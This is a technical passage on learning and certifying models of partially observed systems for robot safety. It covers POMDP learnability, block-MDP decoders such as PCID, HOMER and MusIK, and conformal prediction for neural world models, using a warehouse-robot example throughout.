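Analysts should check how a paper defines α. Liu and colleagues use the smallest singular value of the matrix of observation probabilities, while Chen and colleagues use a norm closer to L1. The two definitions agree for the two warning lights, but with 1,000 hidden states, an L2 margin can correspond to an L1 margin about 32 times smaller. This difference is squared in the number of runs, which changes by a factor of about 1,000.

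### Short memories and feasible computation

A polynomial data requirement doesn't guarantee that the learning can be done efficiently on a computer. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues has to search a large set of POMDPs for the one with the highest achievable value, and no efficient way to do this is known.

*Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) avoids this search by assuming observability, which means that the observations from any two belief states differ by a margin γ in L1 distance. Each observation then tends to bring together beliefs that started far apart, so after enough steps the recent actions and observations approximately determine the belief, whatever it was before. The same researchers had used this property to choose policies for known models in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*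 (2022).

A learner can therefore treat the last L actions and observations as the state of an ordinary MDP and estimate its transitions. To reach every hidden state without observing any of them directly, the algorithm searches for a small set of policies whose observation distributions can be combined to reproduce those of all other policies.

This takes quasi-polynomial time and data, which grow roughly like n^(log n) rather than 2^n. With ten actions and two light readings, there are 3.2 million possible five-step histories and about 10 trillion ten-step histories. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can plan in every observable POMDP, even when the model is known.

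*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) replaces γ-observability with a weaker condition for planning. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the hidden state from one observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state. If ρ is 0.5, at least one of the last seven guesses is right with probability above 99%. The planner can't identify which one, but it can track the probabilities. A linear program finds the best ρ in polynomial time, whereas finding the best γ is NP-hard.

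Decodability makes planning easier but doesn't reduce the data needed for learning. The combination lock has only two possible hidden states at each step, so a random guess achieves a ρ of 0.5. Someone who knows the code can open the lock immediately, but a learner may still need 2^100 runs. But if each observation fully determines the hidden state, the data needed can depend on the number of hidden states instead of the number of observations.

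### Hidden models that no data can distinguish

Two models can have different hidden transitions and predict exactly the same observations. Suppose the warning light comes on in 30% of steps, independently each time. All three of these models explain the data perfectly, with the battery's condition also drawn independently at each step:

| Model | Steps with a low battery | Light on when low | Light on when charged | Chance of a low battery within 100 steps |
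|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate light | 30% | 100% | 0% | Almost 1 |
| Imperfect light | 20% | 70% | 20% | Almost 1 |
| Healthy battery | 0% | 100% | 30% | 0 |

More data narrows the interval around 30% but never rules out any of these models. An uncertainty set over hidden transitions therefore doesn't shrink to a single model. The guaranteed probability of a safety property such as "the battery is never low" stays at 0, however many runs the owner collects.

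A revealing condition doesn't remove this ambiguity. In all three models, the light separates the two battery states by an L1 margin of at least 0.5. The condition makes it possible to learn to predict observations, which is enough if rewards depend on them.

Even when the data determine the hidden probabilities, they don't determine which hidden state is which. Mossel and Roch note that no one can recover these labels even from the exact distribution of observations. Swapping the names "low" and "charged" throughout a model changes none of its predictions, but it turns a claim about the dangerous state into a claim about the safe one. Labels can also differ between actions. Guo, Doroudi and Brunskill point out in *A PAC RL Algorithm for Episodic POMDPs* (2016) that if the analyst learns a separate model for each action, the first state in one may be the fifth in another. They solve this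 by learning a combined state that includes the actions before and after it, so that the labels match across models. The method requires full-rank transition and observation matrices and a chance of reaching every state within two steps.

Uncertainty about observable predictions can still shrink. Liu and colleagues write the probability of a run as a product of matrices, one for each observed step. Renaming the hidden states doesn't change these matrices. If the property concerns something visible, such as whether the scanner at the packing station registers a tote within 100 steps, models that assign the same probabilities to the observations also assign the same probability to the property.

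The owner needs outside information to learn about a property of hidden states. Technicians could measure the battery directly on a test bench and record how often the light comes on at each charge level. If it comes on in 70% of low-battery steps and 20% of the others, then a light that is on in 30% of all steps means the battery is low in 20% of them. The owner could also replace the hidden property with a visible one, such as the robot stopping before it reaches its charger. This works only if the danger shows up during the tests. If a hairline crack in the lift has no visible effect for a year, 100-step runs can't bound its probability.

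### Uncertainty sets for partly observed systems

Schnitzer and colleagues learn interval MDPs from transition counts, which are unavailable when the states are hidden. Robust planning methods for POMDPs mostly leave this problem to the user. According to *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026), they assume that the intervals or sets are known in advance. The paper's own method calculates how far a POMDP's observation probabilities can move before a given policy's performance becomes unacceptable. The owner could use this limit to decide how accurately to calibrate the light. If the permitted deviation is 0.05, about 1,060 bench readings at each charge level are enough to estimate each rate within that deviation with 99% confidence. The transition probabilities would still need a separate justification.

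*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) instead represents the uncertainty as a discrete set of possible models. This suits an owner who suspects one of a few known faults. Data can rule out a candidate model only if that model predicts different observations from the true model under at least one policy that the owner tries.

Liu and colleagues learn an uncertainty set from data. It contains every revealing POMDP whose log-likelihood on the recorded runs is within β of the maximum, where β is of order H(S²A + SO) times a logarithm. With a suitable constant in β, the set contains the true model with the stated confidence. A verifier could take the worst value over the set.

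Shrinking the set takes a lot of data, and searching it takes a lot of computation. For 1,000 hidden states and 1,000 observations, H(S²A + SO) is 1.1 billion, so a wrong model that loses one unit of log-likelihood per run stays in the set for about a billion runs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Finding the extreme model by brute force takes time exponential in H(S²A + SO), which is already 120 for a toy system with two states, two actions, two observations and ten steps.

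## Recovering a small hidden state from rich observations

Unlike a warning light, which gives too little information about the robot's state, a camera gives far more than the analyst needs. Suppose the warehouse robot has no position sensor and steers by camera. It will probably never record the same image twice, so a table with one row per image would never fill up. But if each image also shows the tote and a battery gauge, it comes from exactly one of the robot's 1,000 states.

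*Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) calls such a system a block MDP. It has a small number of hidden states, each of which produces images from its own block, and the blocks don't overlap. A single image therefore determines the hidden state, whereas an observation in a general POMDP can leave it uncertain. The decoder is the function that maps images to hidden states. An analyst who knew it could fill in the ordinary table for 1,000 states, but in practice the analyst has to learn it, usually without ever seeing a hidden state.

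### Learning the hidden states one step at a time

Exploring and learning the decoder depend on each other. The robot needs a decoder to steer towards unfamiliar places, and the decoder needs images from those places. Du and colleagues solve this by working forwards from the dock, where the hidden state is known. For each step of the run, their algorithm, PCID, does the following:

1. It sends the robot to each hidden state found at the previous step, takes a random action and records the next image.
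2. It trains a regression model to predict the previous hidden state and action from that image.
3. It merges images with nearly equal predictions into one hidden state.
4. It counts transitions between the decoded states and plans a policy for reaching each new one.

Suppose the robot turns left or right at a junction with equal probability. A left turn leads to aisle A 90% of the time and to aisle B otherwise, and a right turn does the reverse. Given an image, the best prediction of the probabilities that the robot turned left or right is then (0.9, 0.1) for every image of aisle A and (0.1, 0.9) for every image of aisle B, whatever the lighting. These predictions separate the two groups of images without labels. The L1 distance between them is 1.6, and PCID's guarantee requires this distance to be at least some γ > 0 for every pair of hidden states at the same step.

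That condition can fail. If aisle A is oily in a random half of all runs, the robot's last position and action give no information about the oil. The predictions for oily and dry floor are then identical, even though the images differ.

Misra, Henaff and colleagues (2019) removed the condition in *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, HOMER, trains a classifier to distinguish real transitions from fake ones, which combine the start of one transition with the final image of another. The classifier must assign each image to one of a small number of groups and can use only that assignment, so training puts images that arise in the same way into the same group. HOMER then learns a policy for reaching each group by rewarding the robot when it gets there. Merging oily and dry floor is harmless for this purpose, because every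 policy reaches them in the same proportion.

The merging matters for a safety model because the robot slips more on oil. HOMER's classifier also learns a second grouping, which sorts images by what happens next. Misra and colleagues prove that the first grouping supports exploration, but they have only experimental evidence for the second. Their theorem therefore guarantees a good policy but not accurate transition probabilities.

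PCID and HOMER need every hidden state to be reachable with some minimum probability η. *Representation Learning with Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) avoids this requirement with an algorithm called MusIK, which ignores states that no policy reaches with probability at least ε. MusIK learns by predicting the robot's action from the current image and another that may come many steps later. Using only consecutive images can merge hidden states that behave differently.

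### How many runs the proofs require

The table below compares proven rates for a small system with 20 steps, five hidden states at each step, four actions and a million candidate decoders (|Φ| = 10⁶). S is the total number of hidden states across all steps, which is 100 here. The values use ε = η = 0.05 and leave out constants and most logarithms. OLIVE is a 2017 algorithm that Mhammedi and colleagues include in their comparison.

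| Algorithm | Goal | Order of runs proven to be enough | Value for the small system |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLIVE | A near-optimal policy | S³A²H³ log\|Φ\| / ε² | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| HOMER | Reaching every hidden state | S⁶A³H(S²A + log\|Φ\|) / η³ | 4 × 10²³ |
| MusIK | Reaching every state above the threshold | S¹⁰A²H⁴(S³A + log\|Φ\|) / ε² | 4 × 10³⁵ |

None of these rates depends on the number of possible images, and they depend only logarithmically on the number of candidate decoders. But they grow so steeply with the number of hidden states that the bounds are useless for planning how much data to collect. If the hidden states were visible, the rate for arbitrary later rewards would be about 800,000 runs. OLIVE has the lowest rate in the table, but no one knows how to run it efficiently.

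The term with log|Φ| has a factor of A in HOMER's theorem, but the sample size set in the algorithm implies A³. Mhammedi and colleagues list MusIK's rate as the number of runs needed to find a near-optimal policy, but it covers only exploration. Their theorem for finding a policy requires exploration to within ε/(2SH²), which multiplies the number of runs by 4S²H⁴, or about six billion here.

All these figures are upper bounds, and Mhammedi and colleagues describe the dependence on S, A and H as loose. Experiments suggest that learning can take far fewer runs than these bounds. In one test, HOMER consistently found a near-optimal policy even though random actions had a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of finding the best reward. Du and colleagues tested PCID on a combination lock with three hidden states per step. Standard Q-learning could not solve locks of 15 or more steps within 100,000 runs, although it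 was given the hidden states. PCID received only the observations and needed exponentially fewer runs than Q-learning.

The proven bound on the number of runs is lower when transitions are deterministic. PCID then needs on the order of M²A²H log|G| runs, where M is the largest number of hidden states at any step and |G| is the number of candidate regression models. With a million candidates, that is about 110,000 runs for the small system and 140 billion for a robot with 1,000 hidden states, 10 actions and 100 steps. If the robot's states were visible, 10,000 samples would fill in its whole table.

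### What the proofs assume

The blocks must not overlap. Du and colleagues tested PCID without this assumption by adding Gaussian noise to a code for the hidden state. With three equally likely states, even the best decoder mislabels about 0.04% of observations at a noise level of 0.2 and nearly 2% at 0.3. A robot may still earn a good reward at the higher noise level, but a certificate for 100 steps requires a transition error of at most 0.05%.

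The true decoder must also be among the candidates, an assumption called realizability. Allowing every possible decoder satisfies it, but the logarithm of the class size then grows in proportion to the number of images. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) uses such a class to prove a lower bound. In its construction, the number of possible images grows exponentially with the horizon, and almost every image is new to the learner. Learning the best policy then takes too many samples, even if the learner can reset the system.

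Knowing that the hidden system has a simple structure may not help much either. *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* (2024) shows that, in most well-studied settings with function approximation, a system that needs little data when its states are visible can need a lot when it is observed through images, even after allowing for the size of the decoder class. An analyst therefore can't estimate the data needed by taking the amount for visible states and adding the amount for training a decoder.

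Finally, MusIK is computationally efficient only if it can find the decoder and prediction function with the highest likelihood. HOMER's regression problem is non-convex, and its experiments use neural networks, so the caveat about training low-rank models applies here too.

### Why exploration can be harder than prediction

A standard image classifier learns from labels, but an exploring robot has no labels for its hidden states. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) uses a version of the learning parity with noise problem to show that this lack of labels can make exploration computationally harder than prediction.

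In the simplest example, the hidden state is a single bit. Each image contains a random string, a check bit and an encrypted copy of the hidden bit, which ensures that the image determines its hidden state. The check bit is the parity of a secret subset of the string, flipped if the hidden bit is 1. Noise then flips the result almost half the time.

Suppose the noise leaves the check bit correct 51% of the time. A learner with labels can cancel the hidden bit, which leaves a parity problem with 51% of its rows correct. A learner without labels can only compare two images from the same run, whose hidden bits differ by a known action. Adding the two check bits cancels the hidden bits but combines the noise, so only 50.02% of the rows are correct.

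The proof assumes that parity problems become much harder as the noise approaches 50%. For any chosen polynomial factor, Golowich and colleagues construct block MDPs with longer runs in which exploration takes more computation than prediction by that factor, though the number of runs needed remains polynomial. The result rules out a general proof that good image prediction makes exploration efficient, but the systems are artificial, so it doesn't show that a warehouse camera poses this difficulty.

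The difficulty disappears in some cases. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) notes that the computation is easy if the number of possible observations is polynomial. Golowich and colleagues show that prediction is enough if hidden transitions are deterministic, if each run lasts one step, or if the data already cover every state that any policy might reach.

Rohatgi and Foster (2025) show in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* that, under a mild condition on the candidate decoders, efficient exploration is possible if and only if the learner can efficiently learn to predict an outcome that depends on the hidden states of two images. If technicians can return the robot to the situation in any earlier image, learning to predict from one image at a time is enough.

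A warehouse owner may be able to avoid the problem by labelling images. Ceiling sensors could record the robot's true position, and the robot's own systems could log its battery and tote. By the standard bound for a finite class, about 184,000 independent labelled images are enough to pick, from a million decoders, one with an average error of at most 0.01%, at 99% confidence. The bound assumes that the class contains the true decoder and that training finds a decoder that fits every label. For a neural network with a million 16-bit parameters, the same bound gives 110 billion images.

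### How decoder errors bias the intervals

With a decoder, the analyst can turn camera logs into transition counts and build an interval MDP on the hidden states. The usual confidence intervals account for sampling error but not for hidden states that the decoder labels incorrectly.

Suppose the robot drifts into the walkway in 5% of trials, and the decoder mistakes one in ten walkway images for images of the next cell. The observed share is then about 4.5%. After 1,280 trials the margin is 5 percentage points, so the interval contains the true probability. After 256,000 trials the margin is 0.35 percentage points and the upper limit is about 4.85%, so the interval almost certainly excludes the true 5%.

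Errors in the starting state can bias the estimate more. Suppose 100,000 images include 100 from the cell beside the walkway and 5,000 from a similar cell elsewhere. If the decoder mislabels 1% of the similar cell's images as coming from the cell beside the walkway, 50 of the 150 images with that label are wrong, though they make up only 0.05% of all images. The robot can't drift into the walkway from the similar cell, so the estimated drift probability falls from 5% to 3.3%. The bias depends on how the analyst collected the data. With equal numbers of images from both cells, only about 1% of the images with that label would be wrong.

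To allow for these errors, let u be the probability that a transition recorded for a state-action pair has a wrong label at either end. The distribution of recorded next states then differs from the true one by at most u in total variation distance, or 2u in L1 distance. Adding 2u to the L1 radius makes the set valid again, but more samples don't reduce this added 2u. The 100-step rule allows an L1 radius of 0.001, so u must be below 0.0005 even with unlimited data. If u is 0.00025, half the radius is left for sampling error, and the number of samples needed with five successors per pair quadruples from 340 billion to about 1.4 trillion.

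The analyst can check u on a random sample of recorded transitions whose true states are known from another source. To show that u is at most 0.00025 for all 10,000 pairs at 99% confidence, the analyst must check about 55,000 transitions per pair and find no labelling errors. That is 550 million transitions in total, far fewer than the sampling budget, but each needs an independent record of its true states. The floor plan allows a partial test without those records, since a decoded jump across the warehouse must be an error, but this test can't detect confusion between neighbouring cells.

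If the policy uses the decoder's labels, a mislabelled image can also make the robot in operation take an action meant for another state. If this happens with probability 0.0001 per step, it affects at most 1% of 100-step runs, and the certificate has to allow for that.

### Verifying a policy on the learned model

In a related approach, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez distil a trained policy into a policy on a discrete latent model and bound the gap between that model and the true system. A verifier can then check the small model.

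The coupling argument from the 100-step rule shows how such a bound can work. Let D be the total variation distance between the model's distribution over the next label and the true one, given the current image and action, averaged over the images and actions that the policy encounters in real runs. Over H steps, the probability of any sequence of labels with a given property differs between the model and the real system by at most HD. For the robot, D must therefore be at most 0.0005. If the property concerns the robot's real position, the verifier also has to add the probability that wrong labels change the verdict on a run.

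Measuring D is difficult because each image usually appears only once. A substitute is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the label that actually followed. The average of this substitute is never below D. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 9.2 million independent transitions are enough to estimate the average to within 0.0005 at 99% confidence, however many hidden states there are. But the substitute can be far too large. If the next label has probabilities 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, the substitute averages 0.265 even for a perfect model, and the bound over 100 steps exceeds 1. This method is useful only if transitions are nearly deterministic. Otherwise, the analyst has to compare whole distributions, which again takes more data as the number of successors grows.

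Bounding D still takes much more data than the 1,060 test runs needed to check one property named in advance, but the bound covers every property of the label sequence.

A bound on D limits only an average over what one policy encounters. As with low-rank models, the error in a rarely visited state can still be large, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for a new policy that visits that state often or for a run that starts there.

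PCID's guarantee is stronger. Du and colleagues bound the L1 error of the transition probabilities for every hidden state and action, and the decoder's error rate for every hidden state, but they require every state to be reachable and distinguishable by how the robot got there. The decoder's error rate is still an average over the images that a state produces. If low sun affects one image in 10,000 from a cell, a decoder that is 99.99% accurate for that cell may fail on every low-sun image.

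## Calibrating uncertainty sets for neural world models

A neural network that predicts what a robot's camera will show next has no table of transitions, and the proven bounds on the data needed to train one are far too large to use for planning data collection. Conformal prediction measures the trained network's errors on fresh data, without changing the network. The amount of fresh data needed depends on the desired coverage, not on the number of states. The resulting guarantee is weaker than an interval MDP's.

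### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a network predicts the robot's position after its next move. Split conformal prediction, the most common version of the method, turns each prediction into a set in four steps:

1. Technicians record n transitions that played no part in training.
2. They calculate an error score for each one, such as the distance between the predicted and the actual position.
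3. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. Here α is the permitted chance of a miss.
4. For each new move, the prediction set contains every position whose score would not exceed the threshold.

With 999 transitions and an α of 0.01, the threshold is the 990th smallest error. If that error is 4 cm, the prediction set is a disc of radius 4 cm around the predicted position.

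The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that the new score and the recorded scores are equally likely to occur in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most α. This argument holds for any network and any state dimension, so the set is valid even when the network is inaccurate, though it will be wide.

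The data requirement comes from the third step. If the position in the sorted list of scores exceeds n, the number of calibration transitions, no score exists at that position and the threshold is infinite. A finite threshold therefore requires at least 1/α − 1 transitions, or 99 for an α of 0.01.

A prediction set contains likely outcomes, whereas the uncertainty sets of an interval MDP contain possible probabilities. The difference matters when the system is random. For example, the robot drifts into the walkway in 5% of the fast moves it makes beside it. A 99% prediction set for that move must include the walkway, so a worst-case analysis must assume that the robot drifts there every time. The guaranteed chance of success is then 0, whereas the intervals based on 1,280 trials guarantee 0.845. Conformal sets therefore suit systems that are nearly deterministic, or whose random outcomes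 are all tolerable.

### Coverage on average

The 99% coverage is an average over possible calibration samples. With 99 transitions, the threshold is the largest recorded error, and there is a 37% chance that the resulting set covers less than 99% of future transitions. To be 99% confident of at least 99% coverage, the analyst needs 459 independent transitions.

The 99% is also an average over inputs, known as marginal coverage. If one move in a hundred happens beside the walkway, a 99% set can miss on all of those moves and still be valid. A safety proof would ideally have conditional coverage, which holds at each input.

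Vovk (2012) and Barber and colleagues (2021) proved that no method can provide useful conditional coverage for continuous inputs without assumptions about the system. Suppose a method guarantees 99% coverage at every input, whatever the system. If the system's behaviour changes in a region so small that the calibration data almost certainly contain no points from it, the data look the same and the method returns the same set, although the outcome in that region could now be anywhere. To guarantee coverage there too, the method has to return sets of infinite expected size.

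The analyst can settle for coverage within regions of the state space and calibrate each region separately. Each region needs its own 99 transitions. If the state consists of d numbers and the analyst cuts the range of each in half, there are 2^d regions. A state of 24 numbers has 16.8 million regions and needs 1.7 billion transitions. With ten intervals per number, a state of just five numbers needs 9.9 million transitions. Coverage within each region is still an average, so extending it to single inputs requires an assumption about how smoothly the errors vary.

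Another option needs less data and protects every sufficiently common group of situations at once. If a set misses at most 0.01% of all transitions, it can miss at most 1% of those in any group that makes up at least 1% of the data. Calibrating such a set takes 9,999 transitions, and the set has to be wide to miss so few. It gives little protection to rarer groups, where accidents often happen.

If the robot's 1,000 states are visible, it is practical to calibrate each state-action pair separately. Calibrating all 10,000 pairs takes 990,000 transitions, a tiny fraction of the 340 billion needed for a full table. The resulting sets show which states each action is likely to lead to, but not how often it leads to each one.

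### Calibrating a run of 100 steps

If a 1% chance that the network misses at least once in a 100-step run is acceptable, a union bound allows each step a 0.01% chance of a miss. The calibration set then needs at least 9,999 transitions to give a finite threshold. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) divides the permitted error among the steps this way and sets the threshold to infinity if there are too few transitions.

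Alternatively, the analyst can score each run by its largest error at any step. Then 99 calibration runs are enough to set a threshold that a new run will stay within at every step with 99% probability.

The 9,999 transitions needed for the union bound must be exchangeable, but transitions from the same run depend on one another. Without a simulator, the simplest way to get exchangeable transitions is to take one randomly chosen step from each of 9,999 separate runs. This is enough for the union bound, which depends only on the average chance of a miss per step. Whole-run scores need only 99 runs, about a hundredth as many, although those runs contain 9,900 transitions.

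How much narrower the sets become depends on how the errors cluster. If errors at different steps are independent, the two methods give nearly the same width, because the 99th percentile of the largest error in a run almost equals the 99.99th percentile of single errors. If the same error persists throughout each run, for example because of a worn wheel, the whole-run threshold is only the 99th percentile of single errors. For normally distributed errors, that is 2.6 standard deviations instead of 3.9. With the minimum amount of data, both thresholds equal the largest error recorded, so a single bad run can determine the width.

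When the network predicts the whole run from its starting state, errors grow with time, so a single threshold wide enough for the last step is needlessly wide at the first. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, use a method by Cleaveland and colleagues that weights the error at each step before taking the maximum. They chose the weights on 100 runs and set the threshold on another 900, since using the same runs for both would invalidate the guarantee. In most of their tests, the weighted score and the union bound gave almost the same result, and in one drone task the union bound was better.

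Predicting several steps ahead also requires propagating the one-step sets forward. If the dynamics enlarge any deviation by 5% per step, the radius of the region that the robot might reach grows to about 13 times the one-step radius after ten steps and to about 2,600 times after 100. If a controller instead shrinks deviations by 10% per step, the radius stays below ten times the one-step radius, however long the run. Good feedback control can therefore matter more over long runs than a slightly smaller threshold.

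### When the policy changes

Calibration data come from a particular policy. A new policy leads to different situations, and the network's errors there may be larger even if the network and the physics stay the same.

Mittal and Gupta (2026) measured this effect in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, using a frozen world model that predicts features of the next camera image for a Franka robot arm. Their data were 192 transitions from 15 physical episodes of picking, pushing and folding. The model made larger errors on larger movements (correlation 0.80), so they drew calibration samples that favoured small movements and test samples that favoured large ones, and compared the coverage of nominal 90% sets.

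| Strength of shift | Ordinary sets | Reweighted, true weights | Reweighted, learned weights | Effective sample size, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| Mild | 81.6% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 366 |
| Medium | 69.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 175 |
| Strong | 55.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

Reweighting scales each calibration transition's contribution by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. This weight is the product of two ratios, one for reaching the state and one for choosing the action there. Under the strongest shift, correct weights made the sets about 36% wider.

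The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted transitions that would carry as much information as the weighted sample. It fell from 500 to 73 because a few heavily weighted transitions dominated. Capping the weights at 5 raised it to 125, but coverage dropped to 83.8% because the capped weights correspond to a different policy.

Large weights also raise the minimum number of calibration transitions. The largest weight in this experiment was about 20. For 99% coverage, the set at an input with that weight is finite only if the total weight of the calibration transitions is at least 99 times the input's weight. This requires about 2,000 transitions instead of 99, or about 200,000 with a union bound over 100 steps.

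If the true weights are unknown, a classifier can learn them by distinguishing the old policy's inputs from the new policy's. Training it doesn't require data on what happened after each input. A theorem of Mittal and Gupta bounds the coverage shortfall by the total variation distance between the new policy's input distribution and the one implied by the learned weights. In the strongest shift, this guarantees 89.1% coverage, but calculating the distance requires the new policy's true distribution. Their bound based on the classifier's loss guarantees only 66.5%.

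The experiment confirms the mathematics more than it tests a real deployment. The 500 calibration draws and 10,000 test draws came, with replacement, from the same 192 transitions, so the test contained no new robot motion. The classifier's task was also easy because the researchers constructed the shift from the single feature it used.

The method assumes that the physics stays the same and that the old data cover every situation the new policy enters. It also needs examples of the states the new policy will reach. After the first step, collecting these usually requires running the new policy, and technicians who run it can also record the outcomes and calibrate on them directly.

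Reweighting whole runs is much harder because the ratios multiply at each step. Suppose the old policy chooses between driving slowly and fast by tossing a fair coin at each step, while the new one drives fast 75% of the time. For a single step, the effective sample size is 80% of the actual one. For a 100-step run, the fraction is 0.8^100, or about one in five billion. Matching 99 runs of the new policy would therefore take about 490 billion old runs. Whole-run calibration is efficient for long runs, but it transfers poorly to another policy.

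### Calibrated sets in closed-loop control

When a controller uses its own prediction sets to choose actions, those actions affect which prediction errors occur next. Whether the coverage guarantee still holds therefore depends on how closely the calibration runs match the runs in deployment.

The closest match is the work of Ma and colleagues, who calibrate a fixed policy on complete runs. They trained policies in seven simulated settings, including a pole balanced on a cart, lane following and drone flight. For each policy, they calibrated a neural model on 1,000 runs, with a 10% chance of a miss per run. They then checked whether the predicted sets avoided all unsafe states from 2,000 new starting states. For the cart, they could guarantee safety with high probability for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while policies from competing methods had no useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. In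 two drone tasks, some competing policies also had long guarantees, but only because the drones had learned to stay almost in place.

If x is the share of the N starting states that pass the check, the guaranteed probability of a safe run is

(x − √(ln(2/δ)/2N)) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ)

With N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and the chosen δ of 0.05, this guarantee can't exceed 83%, even if every starting state passes. Counting failures would give a much tighter certificate for a fixed policy, since 1,000 runs without a failure limit the failure probability to about 0.5% at 99% confidence. The model is more useful during training, for working out how to change the policy to make it safer.

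The theorem behind the formula assumes coverage at every fixed starting state. Split conformal prediction guarantees only average coverage, which is enough for a slightly weaker bound. If a share p of all starting states would pass and the sets miss in at most a share α of runs, at least p − α of runs are safe. With p = 0.97 and α = 0.1, this gives 0.87, close to the product p(1 − α). The closed-loop claim depends on the policy, the environment and the distribution of starting states staying the same as in calibration. The method also assumes that the controller observes the full state.

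Nath and colleagues' planner works from camera images and chooses new actions at every step. Their network compresses each image into a few numbers, called a latent state, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. Conformal prediction scales an ellipsoid around each prediction, and the planner carries these ellipsoids forward over five or ten steps to form a tube. It looks for actions that keep the whole tube within the permitted region. Nobody can write a latent-space formula for "the rope touches the obstacle", so they train a second network to recognise violations, with its own conformal threshold.

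The researchers tested this planner in simulation on about 35 random starts and goals per task. The table gives the share of runs that stayed within the limits.

| Task and limit | Planner with tubes | Same constraints, no tubes | Learned safety filter | No constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm, forbidden joint angles | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Moving a cube, gripper below 9 cm | 94% | 31% | 0% | 0% |
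| Two arms moving a rope over an obstacle | 100% | 69% | 37% | 54% |

The tubes clearly helped in the cube and rope tasks, but in the arm task the constraints alone were enough. The statistical evidence from 35 runs is limited, because even if all 35 were safe, the failure rate could still be up to 12% at 99% confidence.

The theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. The permitted miscoverage was 10% for the arm and the cube and 40% for the rope, so for the rope the theorem guarantees at best that 60% of ten-step plans stay inside their tubes. The guarantee doesn't cover the full task, during which the planner replans many times. The theorem also doesn't account for error in the linear approximation of the network used to compute the tubes.

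The closed-loop claim depends on errors during planning being exchangeable with those in the calibration data. The calibration data came from expert runs, whereas the planner searches for actions that look good in the model, sometimes because the model is wrong. The planner therefore has to stay inside an ellipsoid that contains 90% of the calibration states. This keeps it away from unfamiliar states but doesn't stop it from visiting difficult ones more often than the experts did. In Mittal and Gupta's experiment, the test transitions also stayed within the range of the calibration data, but coverage still fell to 55%.

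It is also unclear whether the calibration data were held out. Nath and colleagues say they were, but describe building them from the same expert runs that trained the models. If the network was trained on those transitions, its errors on them would be smaller than on new ones and the ellipsoids would be too small. The calibration sets contain 80,000 to 200,000 transitions, but their size can't correct for either problem.

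Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, calibrate a set of distributions rather than points. Their model predicts a probability distribution over the next latent state, and the set contains all distributions within a certain KL divergence of that prediction. A further condition excludes latent states unlike any in the training data, since a worst-case search would otherwise find impossible futures and make the robot too cautious to act. An adversary network then searches the set for the most dangerous distribution, while a safety filter learns to override actions that would lead to failure.

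The set for a simulated car was calibrated on 1,000 held-out runs, with each run scored by its largest divergence and α set to 0.01. When the car's steering randomly reversed direction, the robust filter reduced failures to 3.8% of test runs, from 11.4% with a filter that relied on the model's average prediction. Failures fell from 21.8% to 2.1% with random pushes instead, and from 44% to 13% in tests with a physical Franka arm.

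Despite the 99% calibration, the filter classified 4.6% of the truly unsafe states as safe in the steering task and 6.6% in the other. The coverage guarantee assumes that the runs in use are exchangeable with the calibration runs, but they may not be, because the filter changes the car's actions. Even if they are, the guarantee covers only the uncertainty set. The adversary is a trained network that may miss the worst case, and its training enforces the set's limits only through penalties, so it can still exceed them somewhat. The lower failure rates are good evidence that the method helps, but they don't guarantee that the filter is safe.

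A simpler design predicts from recent images how likely the run is to stay safe, without predicting the next state. The analyst can sort test runs into ten bands by predicted probability and compare each band with its actual share of safe runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,520 runs per band are enough to estimate all ten shares to within 0.05 at 99% confidence, whatever the image resolution. This result holds only while the same controller drives under the same conditions. If the robot stops whenever the predicted probability is low, later runs will differ from those used for calibration. Each band also mixes different situations, so an image from a blind corner can get a 95% prediction when the true chance of staying safe is much lower.

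### Ensembles and Bayesian variance

Many world models produce their own uncertainty estimates. An ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starting points, and the spread of their predictions is its uncertainty estimate. A Bayesian model starts with a prior distribution over possible systems and updates it using the data, and the spread of the updated distribution represents the remaining uncertainty.

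Neither estimate guarantees coverage by itself. Even if an ensemble's predictions of a single number were exchangeable with the true value, which training does not guarantee, the true value would fall outside the range of five networks' predictions a third of the time, and 99% coverage would require 199 networks. In practice, the networks share training data and often make the same mistakes. If that data doesn't include the oil stain in one aisle, they may all confidently predict a normal move there.

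A Bayesian 99% set contains the truth 99% of the time, averaged over systems drawn from the prior. Marginal coverage is also an average, but over situations the real robot encounters. The owner has one warehouse, and if the prior gives almost no weight to floors like the one there, the Bayesian set can miss far more than 1% of the time. The approximations that make Bayesian neural networks practical can add further errors.

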